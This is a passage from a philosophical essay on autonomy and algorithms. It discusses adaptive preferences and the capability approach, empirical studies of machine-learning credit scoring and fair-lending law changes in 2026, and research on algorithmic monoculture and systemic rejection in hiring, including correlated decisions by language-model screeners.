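Prunkl counts adaptive preferences among the threats to authenticity. They are also Sen's reason for not judging people's lives by their feelings. He describes beggars, landless labourers, overworked servants and "the subdued and subjugated housewife reconciled to her role and her fate". If we measured only their satisfaction, we might conclude that they needed little help.

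Suppose Dana gives up on the jobs she wanted and goes to work in a warehouse. Three years later, she rates her job satisfaction at eight out of ten in a survey. A colleague who turned down a nursing place because he preferred the warehouse gives the same rating. Sen makes a similar comparison between someone who is fasting and someone who is starving. They may be equally undernourished, but the person fasting could eat. To distinguish Dana from her colleague, researchers would need to ask what else each of them could have done.

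Software can reinforce the adaptation. If Dana no longer opens adverts for nursing, a job site that learns from clicks may stop showing them to her. The company could then point to her clicks, and even to her satisfaction, as evidence that the site shows her what she wants. Ranking options by the preferences Dana might have would fail too, because if she can no longer imagine wanting to be a nurse, this method wouldn't count losing the nursing place as a loss of freedom.

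Sen tries to avoid this by asking what people "have reason to value". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three interpretations of that phrase. It could mean what people have themselves reasoned is valuable, what they would value after proper reflection or public discussion, or what is valuable whether or not they think so. Dana's resignation might fit the first interpretation, since she may have thought hard about it, but the third lets other people overrule her.

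Being content isn't proof of adaptation. Dana may have discovered that she likes regular hours and hates hospitals. An investigator could ask whether she stopped wanting to be a nurse before or after the refusals, and whether she would take a nursing place if someone offered her one now. Her answers would be better evidence than a satisfaction score, though still imperfect.

### Who decides which capabilities count?

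Nussbaum argues that a life worthy of human dignity requires the capabilities on her list. Sen refuses to endorse any fixed list drawn up by theorists, because he thinks the people concerned should use public reasoning and democratic procedures to decide which capabilities matter. Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, argue that readers miss this when they think Sen merely replaces utility with capability as the thing to measure. On their reading, his idea of justice requires people to help define what counts and how it should count.

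Critics complain that Sen has never explained in detail how this would work. People are also unlikely to agree on how much each capability matters, but Sen replies that they may not need to. In one of his examples, four people think a unit of literacy matters a half, a third, a quarter or a fifth as much as a unit of health. All four would still prefer two units of health and one of literacy to one of health and two of literacy. Similarly, the residents of Dana's town might disagree about the value of weekend trips but agree that everyone should be able to reach a job and a doctor. That agreement would be enough to start checking what screening systems do to people, and it would keep the companies that sell the systems from choosing which capabilities count.

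A related worry is that any official view of what people should be able to do is paternalistic. Sen and Nussbaum answer that they want to protect opportunities, which people can decide whether to use. Nobody would make Dana train as a nurse. London and Heidari likewise say that someone may work such long hours that they fall below a minimum, as long as they could really have done otherwise. This answers most of the worry but not all, because even a list of opportunities reflects somebody's opinion about what makes a life go well.

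### How much would a regulator need to know?

A credit file doesn't record whether an applicant lives near a bus stop, has a disability or has to pick up a child at five. Measuring capability takes more information than measuring income or satisfaction, and collecting that information could leave applicants worse off. A lender that knew Dana would lose her job without a car could charge her more.

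But a regulator could collect these facts instead of lenders, and only from a sample of rejected applicants. Six months after the rejection, it could ask them whether they could get to work, see a doctor and pay the rent. It could limit itself to what Sen calls basic capabilities, such as minimal levels of health, shelter and education, which are easier to agree on. It would also have to ask what alternatives people had. Researchers often measure functionings because they are easier to observe, but then they again have trouble telling fasting from starvation.

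### Is this still about autonomy?

A sceptic could say that the capability standard measures how well people's lives are going, or how fairly society treats them, rather than their autonomy. Some of the literature supports this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the capability approach as concerned with the freedom to achieve well-being. Sen holds that getting rid of malaria increases people's capability even though, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't give them more options, which makes the increase sound like an improvement in welfare.

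Sen distinguishes well-being freedom from agency freedom, which includes the freedom to pursue goals that make you worse off. Someone who gives up a promising career to campaign for global justice may end up poorer and in danger, but they are still directing their own life. A measure of capability that includes such choices covers more than welfare. Ending malaria can also increase agency, because people who aren't ill can carry out more of their plans.

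Justice is easier to separate, because the capability approach specifies what to compare but not how much each person is owed. We could establish that the refusal took away Dana's chance to become a nurse before deciding whether that was unfair, and someone who thought the lender was within its rights could accept that finding.

The sceptic is right that capability leaves out part of autonomy. A person can have a large capability set and choose badly from it because somebody is manipulating them. They can also depend on another person's goodwill for their options, as Alder's customers do.

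## What does the evidence from credit scoring show?

The example assumes that Alder and Birch refuse the same 50 people. When a real lender changes its scoring model, it changes who gets loans and what interest rates they pay. A low score can also make it harder to rent a flat or find work. These effects don't always go in the same direction, so a study that measures only one of them can easily mislead.

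### Sorting borrowers more finely

The influential study *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of predicting which US mortgage borrowers would default. One was a logit model, a traditional formula that adds up weighted facts about the borrower and the loan. The other was a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees and can find patterns a simple formula misses, such as a low income that matters only when the loan is large. The mortgages dated from 2009 to 2013, so the results reflect an early stage of the technology.

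The random forest predicted default more accurately, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the change. The researchers then simulated a market in which lenders used each model to set rates and decide whom to accept. In a column for VoxEU, they report that machine learning had unequal effects on the interest rates of people who got mortgages but helped disadvantaged groups get them.

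A more accurate model can increase approvals and still leave some borrowers worse off. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 8%. The old model puts 100 borrowers at 5%, so the lender approves them all at the same rate. The new model puts 60 of them at 2% and 40 at 9.5%. The average is still 5%, but the 60 get cheaper loans and the 40 get none. The old model puts another 100 people at 10%, so the lender refuses them all. The new model puts half of them at 4% and half at 16%, so 50 can now borrow. Total approvals rise from 100 to 110, but 40 people can no longer borrow even though they did nothing differently. If the lender charged those 40 more instead of refusing them, approvals would rise further and the gap in prices would widen.

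Fuster and colleagues considered two reasons why a flexible model might treat racial groups differently. It might infer borrowers' race from other variables, which they call triangulation, or it might capture the relationship between those variables and default more accurately. They attributed most of the difference in interest rates to the second. If they are right, removing every variable correlated with race would do little to close the gap.

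The approval result needs more caution than the price result. It comes from a simulated market, and other economists have cited an earlier version of the study as a warning that machine learning can lower approval rates for disadvantaged groups. Whether it does presumably depends on how many people the old model mistakenly rejected.

### Thin files

Some of those mistakes come from a lack of information. A person who has had one credit card for a year has a "thin file", and a lender can't learn much from it. To measure how much this matters, Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit reports for 50 million anonymised Americans to property deeds and to marketing data on income and ethnicity.

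Any such study is difficult because nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson checked whether people who had been refused a mortgage defaulted on other debts, such as a car loan. They also used the timing of examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to lend throughout their local areas. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, so the extra borrowers they accept show how well people near the cut-off tend to repay.

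They found that a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who later defaults has a worse score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. If the score put 80 out of 100 such pairs in the right order for other applicants, a 7% drop would mean it got about 74 right.

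A less accurate score isn't necessarily a lower one. To see why it can still cost someone a loan, it helps to look at how a careful lender uses a score it doesn't fully trust. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender's estimate of an applicant is:

estimate = average + *w* × (score − average), where *w* = *V* / (*V* + *N*)

Here *V* is the variance of applicants' true creditworthiness, and *N* is the variance of the error in the score. If the score has no error, *w* is 1 and the lender relies on the score alone. The larger the error, the more weight the lender gives to the average.

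Suppose Ruth and Omar both score 680, the average is 600, and the lender requires an estimate of at least 650. True creditworthiness has a standard deviation of 50 points. Ruth has repaid loans for fifteen years, and the error in her score has a standard deviation of 25 points, so *w* is 0.8 and the lender's estimate is 664. Omar has little credit history. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the error is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, and applying that ratio to Omar gives his error a standard deviation of 55 points. His *w* is about 0.45, so the lender's estimate is 636 and he doesn't get the loan. The lender can do this without knowing Omar's ethnicity, because it can see that there is little in his file.

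The error can also help a borrower. If Ruth and Omar had both scored 560 and the lender required only 575, it would estimate 568 for Ruth and 582 for Omar, and only Omar would get the loan. So noise mainly hurts good borrowers who need to stand out from the average, since they have no way to show how good they are.

Blattner and Nelson tried to reduce the gap in accuracy by training separate models for each group, giving minority borrowers more weight in training, and using machine learning on hundreds of features from credit reports. None of these methods reduced it meaningfully. Differences in what credit files contained, such as how many loans they covered and for how long, explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no history of default, and may partly reflect how lenders report missed payments, or real differences in how predictable default is.

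A five-year-old study estimates that the gap in approval rates would shrink by up to half if scores were equally precise for everyone. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom it already made economic sense to lend to. Lenders' models have improved since then, but this finding should hold up better than most because a newer model can't recover the history of a loan that nobody made.

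Being refused also makes Omar more likely to be refused again. Without a loan he can't build a record of repaying one, and without a record lenders will be just as uncertain about him in three years. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", borrowing a term economists use for unemployment that persists because people have been unemployed. This effect is easy to miss under a theory that treats each refusal separately, but it counts heavily under the capability standard, because the lender's decision affects what Omar can do for years, including in dealings with other lenders.

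### Borrowers whom the old scores missed

Lenders can also use information from outside the credit file, such as rent payments, bank account records, education or work history. This is usually called alternative data, and its use provides the strongest evidence that algorithms can widen people's options.

In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that oversees consumer lending, published results from Upstart, an online lending platform whose model used applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and its average interest rates were 16% lower. Upstart ran the comparison itself, under an agreement with the bureau.

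*Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) examined a large lending platform's records in more detail, comparing its decisions with those a traditional model would have made about the same people. Under the traditional model, applicants would have been 70% more likely to be refused, and those it approved would have paid more. People with low scores and short credit histories who were nevertheless unlikely to default gained the most from the platform's model. Omar could be one of them. Approval and price both improved here, unlike in the mortgage simulation, because the lender had new information and not just a better way to analyse existing information.

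These results have limits. They compare a real lender with a hypothetical one, and an applicant whom the traditional model refused might have found a loan elsewhere. They also cover only people who chose to apply to an online lender. Still, many of the applicants whom the traditional model refused got loans and repaid them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that algorithmic lending mainly shuts people out.

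Alternative data can make it harder for borrowers to keep their finances private, which approval rates don't measure. If Omar gets his loan by letting the lender read his bank statements, he gains an option, like the driver who takes a discount for being monitored. But if most good borrowers share their statements, lenders may start to treat applicants who refuse as bad risks. Those applicants would then have to pay more for credit or go without it.

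### Does a low score follow people elsewhere?

Landlords, insurers and employers also use credit information, so a bad record could make it harder to get housing, insurance or a job, as well as a loan. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Bad Credit, No Problem?* by comparing people whose credit reports had just been cleared of a bankruptcy with people whose reports still showed one. They could do this because US credit reports stop showing Chapter 13 personal bankruptcies after seven years and Chapter 7 personal bankruptcies after ten.

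After the mark was removed, people's scores rose sharply. They borrowed more on credit cards and took out more mortgages, so the mark had been keeping some of them from buying a home. But tax records showed no effect on their employment or earnings, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large one. The researchers attribute this difference to lenders relying mainly on credit reports, while employers have many other ways to judge an applicant.

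That is good news for people with bad credit, at least in the job market. But the result is an average for people who had been bankrupt years earlier, and it is weak evidence about somebody like Dana, who needs a car to get to work. Not having a car would hurt her job prospects whether or not any employer saw her credit report. The study also doesn't measure what happens to tenants.

Stopping others from seeing a credit score doesn't always help the people the score was hurting. Several US states have banned employers from checking credit reports. Bartik and Nelson, in *Deleting a Signal*, found that the bans made Black job seekers less likely to find work. They think employers fell back on other signals, such as interviews, which were even less reliable for Black applicants. Omar's problem with the lender was too little information, and a ban can create the same problem with an employer.

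### What the United States changed in 2026

Until this year, an American disadvantaged by a neutral-looking scoring model had a possible legal argument against the model itself. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lending discrimination by sex and marital status, and since 1976 it has also covered race, religion, age and some other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the Act, included an "effects test", also called disparate-impact liability. Under this test, a practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no adequate business justification, even if the lender meant no harm.

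The bureau removed the effects test in April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The change matters particularly for software because the old official commentary noted that people could use the test to challenge neutral factors in credit scoring systems. The bureau replaced that note with a remark that such systems generally "treat all applicants objectively".

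A lender still can't use a neutral factor as a stand-in for race if it designed or applied the factor intending to favour or harm people by race. The rule doesn't cover the triangulation that Fuster and colleagues describe, in which a model infers people's race from other data without being designed to. It is less clear whether the rule applies to a lender that finds this happening in its own model and doesn't correct it.

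The CFPB also narrowed two other protections:

- **Discouragement.** The old rule forbade statements that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited ground, from applying. The new one covers only statements that the lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. Encouraging one group to apply no longer counts as discouraging people who weren't meant to see the message.
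- **Special purpose credit programs.** These let lenders set up loans for groups who would otherwise struggle to get credit. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. The programs must also now serve people who would not get the credit at all, whereas before they could include people who would probably get it on worse terms.

The first of these affects people like the 55-year-old who never saw the job advert. A lender's advertising system could show its best offers only to people in certain neighbourhoods, and the people it left out could not complain under this part of the rule. Rouzer (2026), writing for the National Consumer Law Center in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, says the old protection had stopped lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities. The change to credit programs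 mainly affects price. A bank can no longer use such a program to offer a fairer rate to people who could already borrow, but only at a high cost.

The bureau bases its argument on the text of the credit law. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under some other laws, including the Fair Housing Act in 2015, partly because those laws mention effects. The credit law doesn't, and the Court has never decided whether it allows such claims. Regulators in the 1970s relied on congressional reports, one of which said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", but the bureau argues that a report isn't a law. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulator has taken this position, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

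Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, a Californian advocacy group, sued in Washington, D.C. on 27 May, along with two companies that sell fair-lending compliance services and so have a business interest in the old rule. In their complaint, they argue that the change contradicts fifty years of consistent decisions by Congress, regulators and courts (NFHA, 2026). According to Orrick (2026), a law firm, they also argue that the bureau's acting director was not lawfully in office, which would make the rule invalid whatever the Act means. On 29 October, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts, challenging the same three changes.

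Some states are moving the other way. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and elsewhere. California's legislature passed a bill to strengthen the state's enforcement. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association promptly sued. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race. This objection is serious because a lender that is liable for unequal results has a reason to adjust its model with race in mind, and federal law forbids it to treat applicants differently by race.

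The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, but it doesn't cover car loans like the one Dana wanted. The change to Regulation B therefore matters more to her than to someone buying a house.

Followers of Hayek could welcome the new rule because it leaves lenders freer to set their own terms. Republican theorists have a reason to regret it even if they don't mind unequal results. The effects test gave people who had no part in designing the software some control over it by letting them challenge the choice of model, though they usually had to go to court to do so.

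### More loans, and some people with no lender

The effects test would not have helped everyone who loses from a new model. Suppose the only lender in a town switches to machine learning. The old model approved 600 of 1,000 applicants. The new one approves 120 people the old one refused and refuses 40 the old one approved, so 680 people now get loans. The lender's losses don't rise, nobody has misled anyone, and the 120 include several people like Omar.

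Nothing here violates the non-manipulation standard. Most non-interference theorists would see 80 more agreements between willing parties and no interference with the 40, though Hayek might worry about the monopoly. Under the capability standard, the gains to the 120 count, but what the 40 can still do also matters. If one of them can no longer get to work or to a doctor, Nussbaum would not let the others' gains make up for it. London and Heidari's conditions also apply, because these 40 could get a loan before the switch and now can't.

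Pettit would be concerned about all 1,000 if the lender, like Alder, can change its model without asking anyone. Approving more people doesn't reduce that power and may increase it, since more people now have a loan they would hate to lose.

The 40 could ask the lender for its reasons, but that wouldn't let them change the model. Under the old Regulation B, they might have challenged the model in court if they were disproportionately women, for example, or members of one ethnic group. If all they have in common is that a random forest rates them slightly riskier than a logit did, neither version of the rule gives them any say in the model.

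## What happens when many employers use the same hiring software?

The 40 borrowers the new model refused lived in a town with only one lender. Job seekers can usually try many employers, but that helps them less if those employers all use the same software.

Suppose Dana applies for five jobs, and each employer's software rejects 40% of applicants. If the five programs' decisions are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 1%. If the employers all use the same program with the same settings, she gets the same result five times, so the chance is 40%.

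The same number of applications pass whether the employers use independent programs or a shared one. If 100 people apply to all five employers, 300 of the 500 applications pass. With independent programs, about 99 people pass at least once, and most of them pass two, three or four times. With a shared program, 60 people pass at all five employers and the other 40 pass at none.

Algorithmic monoculture is when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop. Its critics worry most about systemic rejection, in which a person is turned down everywhere they apply.

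### Why repetition might be wrong when one rejection isn't

Suppose Dana lists her hobbies at the top of her CV. One employer's software learned from a few hundred past employees, and by chance several who also listed their hobbies first had left within a year. The software marks her down for it, and she doesn't get an interview.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman would say that the employer hasn't wronged Dana just by using an arbitrary rule, by which they mean one that serves the employer's own aims badly. An employer with such a rule passes over good applicants, but it has no duty to them to pursue its own interests well. It would wrong Dana if it rejected her because of her race or broke a promise to consider only her qualifications, but not because its rule was arbitrary.

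Creel and Hellman think this changes when the same rule spreads across an industry. Dana then loses most of the jobs she could do, and excluding someone from so many jobs needs a justification. Employers can defend an accurate rule by saying that it helps them find good staff, but they can't say this about an arbitrary one. Even accuracy may not be enough if the person has almost no other jobs open to them. So Creel and Hellman want remedies that make decisions less uniform, not only less arbitrary. Breaking up a dominant vendor might not achieve this, because rival companies often train their software on the same data, and it picks up the same accidental patterns.

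In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) recount a real case described by the writer Cathy O'Neil. Kyle Behm was repeatedly rejected for jobs, then learned that every firm he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. That may also have been discrimination, but on Creel and Hellman's argument, he would have had a complaint even if the algorithm had marked him down for his hobbies.

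In later work, Creel asks what rules people could reasonably refuse to live under. She argues that people whom every employer screens out could reject the whole system, as long as a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion and not just shift it to other people.

### Four million applications to one vendor

The best evidence on systemic rejection comes from pymetrics, the vendor that scored applicants on how they played online games. Bommasani and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

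Some people would fail everywhere even if every decision were independent, so the researchers needed a baseline. Suppose three positions recommend 70%, 60% and 50% of their applicants. If we pick one applicant at random from each position, the chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. Now suppose 10% of the people who applied to all three positions failed every time. The extra four percentage points mean that the three decisions were correlated.

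In the pymetrics data, systemic rejection was more common than independent decisions would produce, for every number of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The figure would have been about 3% if each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants. Among people who applied to ten, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about one in 6,000 by the same calculation. These comparisons are rough because they use the average rejection rate, while the researchers' baseline used each position's actual rate.

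The 4% figure has attracted attention, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so it represents about 20 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it covers nearly 36,000 applicants. Both figures cover only positions that pymetrics screened, so some of these applicants may have found work with employers that didn't use pymetrics.

Part of the correlation came from companies using exactly the same model, since 42 models served more than one company. But few people applied to two companies that shared a model. More often, different models scored the same stored game results, and models that gave similar weight to the same traits tended to reject the same people.

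The researchers then looked for the same pattern among employers that mostly didn't share a vendor. Between 2019 and 2021, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and recorded which got a callback. The independent baseline was accurate for this data. It predicted that 43.8% of applicants with three applications would get no callbacks, and the actual figure was 41.6%. With fifteen applications, the prediction was 1.6% and the actual figure was 1.9%.

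This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Kline and his co-authors designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally attractive, so employers had little reason to agree on which ones to reject. Real applicants differ, so careful recruiters working independently would probably reject many of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the pymetrics applicants were, and they acknowledge that this affects their finding. Their data show that rejections were correlated, but not how many were mistakes.

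People who got no recommendations might simply have applied for the wrong jobs. To check, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least one model, and the least successful applicant got 52, or about 11%. This is somewhat reassuring, but if that person had picked ten models at random, they would still have had about a one-in-three chance of getting no recommendations.

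Nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test. For each person, they listed the models used for jobs that shared applicants with the jobs the person had applied for, an average of 145 models. To bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, people had to apply to 25 of the models on their list, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only sent the application on to a recruiter.

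The study also found racial disparities that an average across all employers would hide. Under the "four-fifths rule" used by US regulators, a hiring process may have an adverse impact if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group and the difference is statistically significant. Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which passes. But among positions with enough data to test, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. Almost 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.

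If the Pymetrics models for those positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful one, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each of its models. Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors should test each position separately, because a vendor could recommend only men as doctors and only women as nurses and still have equal rates overall.

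Discrimination law gives regulators a reason to investigate these disparities, but it doesn't clearly give them one when every employer rejects someone for playing a game too cautiously, unless caution is linked to a legally protected characteristic.

### Do different language models make different choices?

The pymetrics records end in 2022, and employers increasingly use large language models to assess applicants. They can choose among models from many companies, which could prevent monoculture if the models differ enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests how much they differ.

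In one test, 71 models answered the same multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes matched, even when different companies had built them.

Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They used the ratings to simulate 20 employers filling the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had instead picked a quarter of applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. If all 20 had used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every employer would have interviewed the same quarter.

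Using different models helped a lot, but their decisions were still far from independent. Some of the 20% were presumably poor matches for the job, and rejecting them everywhere may have been right. The models are also about two years old, so the exact figure is out of date. But since more accurate models agreed more, there is little reason to expect that progress alone has made them more varied.

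In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) investigated when in training models start to agree. They compared the base and post-trained versions of ten models, each from a different company. A base version has learned only to predict text, while a post-trained version has had further training to make it more useful. For vacancies in 76 occupations, each model chose which of two invented candidates to call for an interview.

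The researchers counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If each model's preference had been an independent coin toss, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual rates were 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

Most of the increase came because post-trained models gave more weight to how well a candidate's skills, degree and past jobs matched the vacancy, a change employers would welcome. This made the models agree more often about who was better qualified. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older candidates, and on average post-training lowered those candidates' callback rate by 3.6 percentage points. With the post-trained models, 20.1% of older candidates were systemically excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger ones.

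This test probably overstates how often people would fail everywhere, because all ten models compared the same two candidates. A real applicant who loses to a strong rival at one company may face weaker competition at the next, especially if the first company has already hired that rival.

### The same number of people get jobs

Hedden, a philosopher, and Raghavan, a computer scientist, build on this point about rivals. They first dispute that getting past the software matters much in itself. Creel counts people as having had a chance at a job only if a human considers their application. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a team that missed the playoffs never had a chance of winning the championship. Passing the screen may give someone confidence or interview practice, but it does them little good if they don't get the job and perhaps never learn that they passed.

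They therefore ask who ends up with a job. To test the most extreme kind of monoculture, they imagine that software makes every hiring decision and that all firms use the same ranking. The first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on down the list. Being rejected by one firm doesn't mean being rejected by all of them, because each firm chooses from the candidates who are left.

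The computer scientists Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share software. Suppose the five employers in the opening example have 12 vacancies each, making 60 jobs for 100 people. With independent software, 99 people pass at least one screen, but 39 of them still end up without a job. Shared software raises the proportion who fail every screen from 1% to 40%, but 40 people go without a job in either case.

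Hedden and Raghavan use a small example to show why shared software needn't put a particular person at greater risk. Candidates A, B and C want jobs at two firms, each with one vacancy, and Firm 1 chooses first. We know nothing about the software, so we treat every ranking as equally likely.

- If the firms share software, there are six possible rankings. C misses out in the two that put C last, so the risk is 2/6, or one in three.
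- If each firm has its own software, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C misses out if Firm 1 puts A first (two of its six rankings) and Firm 2 puts B above C (three of its six), which accounts for 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. C also misses out if Firm 1 puts B first and Firm 2 puts A above C, which accounts for another 6. The risk is 12/36, again one in three.

With separate software, C could even rank second at both firms and get neither job, because Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 hires B. If the firms shared a ranking, whoever came second would always get the second job.

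How sharing software affects social groups depends on what we know about the available programs. If every program ranks some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that the group it disfavours does worst, while using a mix of programs might give somebody from every group a job. If no program is that biased, a shared one can't shut out a whole group, but a mix still could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan don't think either assumption is obviously more realistic. They add that bias may be easier to find and fix when there is only one program.

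### Does shared software leave people less able to help themselves?

Someone who fails at one firm can normally improve their CV, practise for interviews and do better at the next. One objection to a central hiring platform is that people lose this chance if it scores them once and for all. Hedden and Raghavan find the objection unconvincing because it assumes the software scores people only on things they can't change. Better software would take account of a new qualification or a good year at work.

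They also point out that when firms use different software, some of the control applicants have comes from being able to apply to more firms, which is easier for people with time and money. Kim and colleagues found this effect in their simulations. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one. When all the firms used the same language model, the person who sent 30 was only about twice as likely.

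College admissions provide another example. Suppose half of a country's colleges accept one entrance exam and half accept another. If every college starts to accept both, a student who is good at only one exam can apply anywhere. But a student with the energy to prepare for both loses an advantage, because everybody now competes for every place. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture redistributes the rewards for effort more than it reduces people's control.

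This is a fair answer to the general objection, but it doesn't excuse every system. Pymetrics reused game results for 330 days, which came close to the arrangement that Hedden and Raghavan treat as a caricature. During that time, an applicant who had played the games with a fever could do little except look for employers that didn't use pymetrics.

### When the number of jobs isn't the whole story

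The claim that the same number of people end up without a job depends on employers filling every vacancy. An employer whose software recommends nobody suitable may leave a post empty for months. Firms that share a ranking may also compete for the same few people and fail to hire, a problem that Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge.

They suggest that their argument also covers lending, since lenders have roughly fixed amounts to lend, but evidence from credit makes this doubtful. Upstart's model approved more applicants than a traditional one, so the number of people who could borrow depended partly on the software. If every lender used the traditional model, they would all reject those extra borrowers, and the money would not necessarily go to anyone else.

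How long the same people stay out of work also matters. Two towns could each have 40 people out of work every year for five years, but in one it might be the same 40 throughout, while in the other it might be different people each year. Long unemployment uses up savings, damages health and makes future interviews less likely. Under the capability standard, the first town is much worse for those 40 people.

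Hedden and Raghavan reply that varied software could also leave out the same people year after year. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C, Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, and each firm hires its top candidate. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms still hire A and C, and B is still unemployed. If the firms shared a ranking, they would hire the top two, so a change in who ranked last would always change who missed out. But varied software lets B look for a third firm with a different program, which is impossible if every firm uses the same one. Finding out which effect is larger would take data on the same applicants over several years, including whether they found work.

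Hedden and Raghavan do accept one objection, that employers learn less about candidates when they all use the same software. In their simulations, varied software was better at finding good candidates than a single program of the same quality, because the firms together used more independent estimates. Varied software also gives undervalued people more chances to prove themselves. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform scroll past someone's profile, the platform may stop showing it, and nobody will discover that the person was a good candidate.

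A vendor could answer this objection by combining many programs into one that averages their scores. In the simulations, the combined program chose better candidates than the separate programs did. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this would always be practical, because someone would still have to build all the separate programs. Every employer using the combined program would also undervalue the same people.

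Their argument weakens objections to monoculture based on counting rejections more than it weakens the objection that people need alternatives. Hayek's defence of the employer's freedom relied on applicants being able to turn to many other employers who could decide differently. If forty employers follow one vendor's scores, an applicant faces the same judgement at all of them. Pettit would object to the vendor's power even if its scores were excellent.

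But monoculture can give successful applicants more choice. Peng and Garg showed that, in their model, everyone who gets a job under a shared ranking gets it at their favourite firm, because the firms all want the same candidates. Kim and colleagues' simulations with language models gave similar results. So shared software needn't reduce the total number of options. It gives some people several offers to choose from, which is good for their autonomy, while the people at the bottom of the ranking have none.

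### Would a random choice of software help?

Creel and Hellman's remedy is to add randomness. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. A vendor normally picks one and uses it for everyone, but it could keep them all and choose one at random for each application.

Suppose a vendor has five such models and serves all five employers to which Dana applied. If only one of the models would reject her and the vendor picks one model at random for all five employers, she has a one-in-five chance of being rejected everywhere. If the vendor picks at random separately for each employer, that chance is (1/5)^5, or about one in 3,000. If four of the models would reject her, picking separately lowers the chance from 80% to about 33%. If all five would, she is rejected everywhere under either method.

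The method therefore works best when models disagree, but the language model studies suggest they often agree. A vendor could try to build more varied models, but some agreement reflects applicants' real qualifications, and employers will want to keep that agreement.

Randomising also doesn't create any jobs. When Dana gets one through a lucky draw, another applicant misses out, so the draw may not meet Creel's own condition that the alternative reduce exclusion rather than shift it to someone else. The main benefit of randomising is that the same people are less likely to lose every time. But people who can send 30 applications gain more from it than people who can send three, because each application gives them another chance.

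The philosopher John Broome argued that when people have equal claims to something that can't be shared, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. He thought people with weaker claims should usually have some chance too. Hedden and Raghavan reply that job applicants don't have equal claims, because some are better qualified, and that even on Broome's view a lottery can be less fair than a fixed choice. Suppose the fair chances for two candidates would be 90% and 10%. Hiring the stronger one gives them 100% and 0%, which is closer to fair than the 50% each would get from a coin toss.

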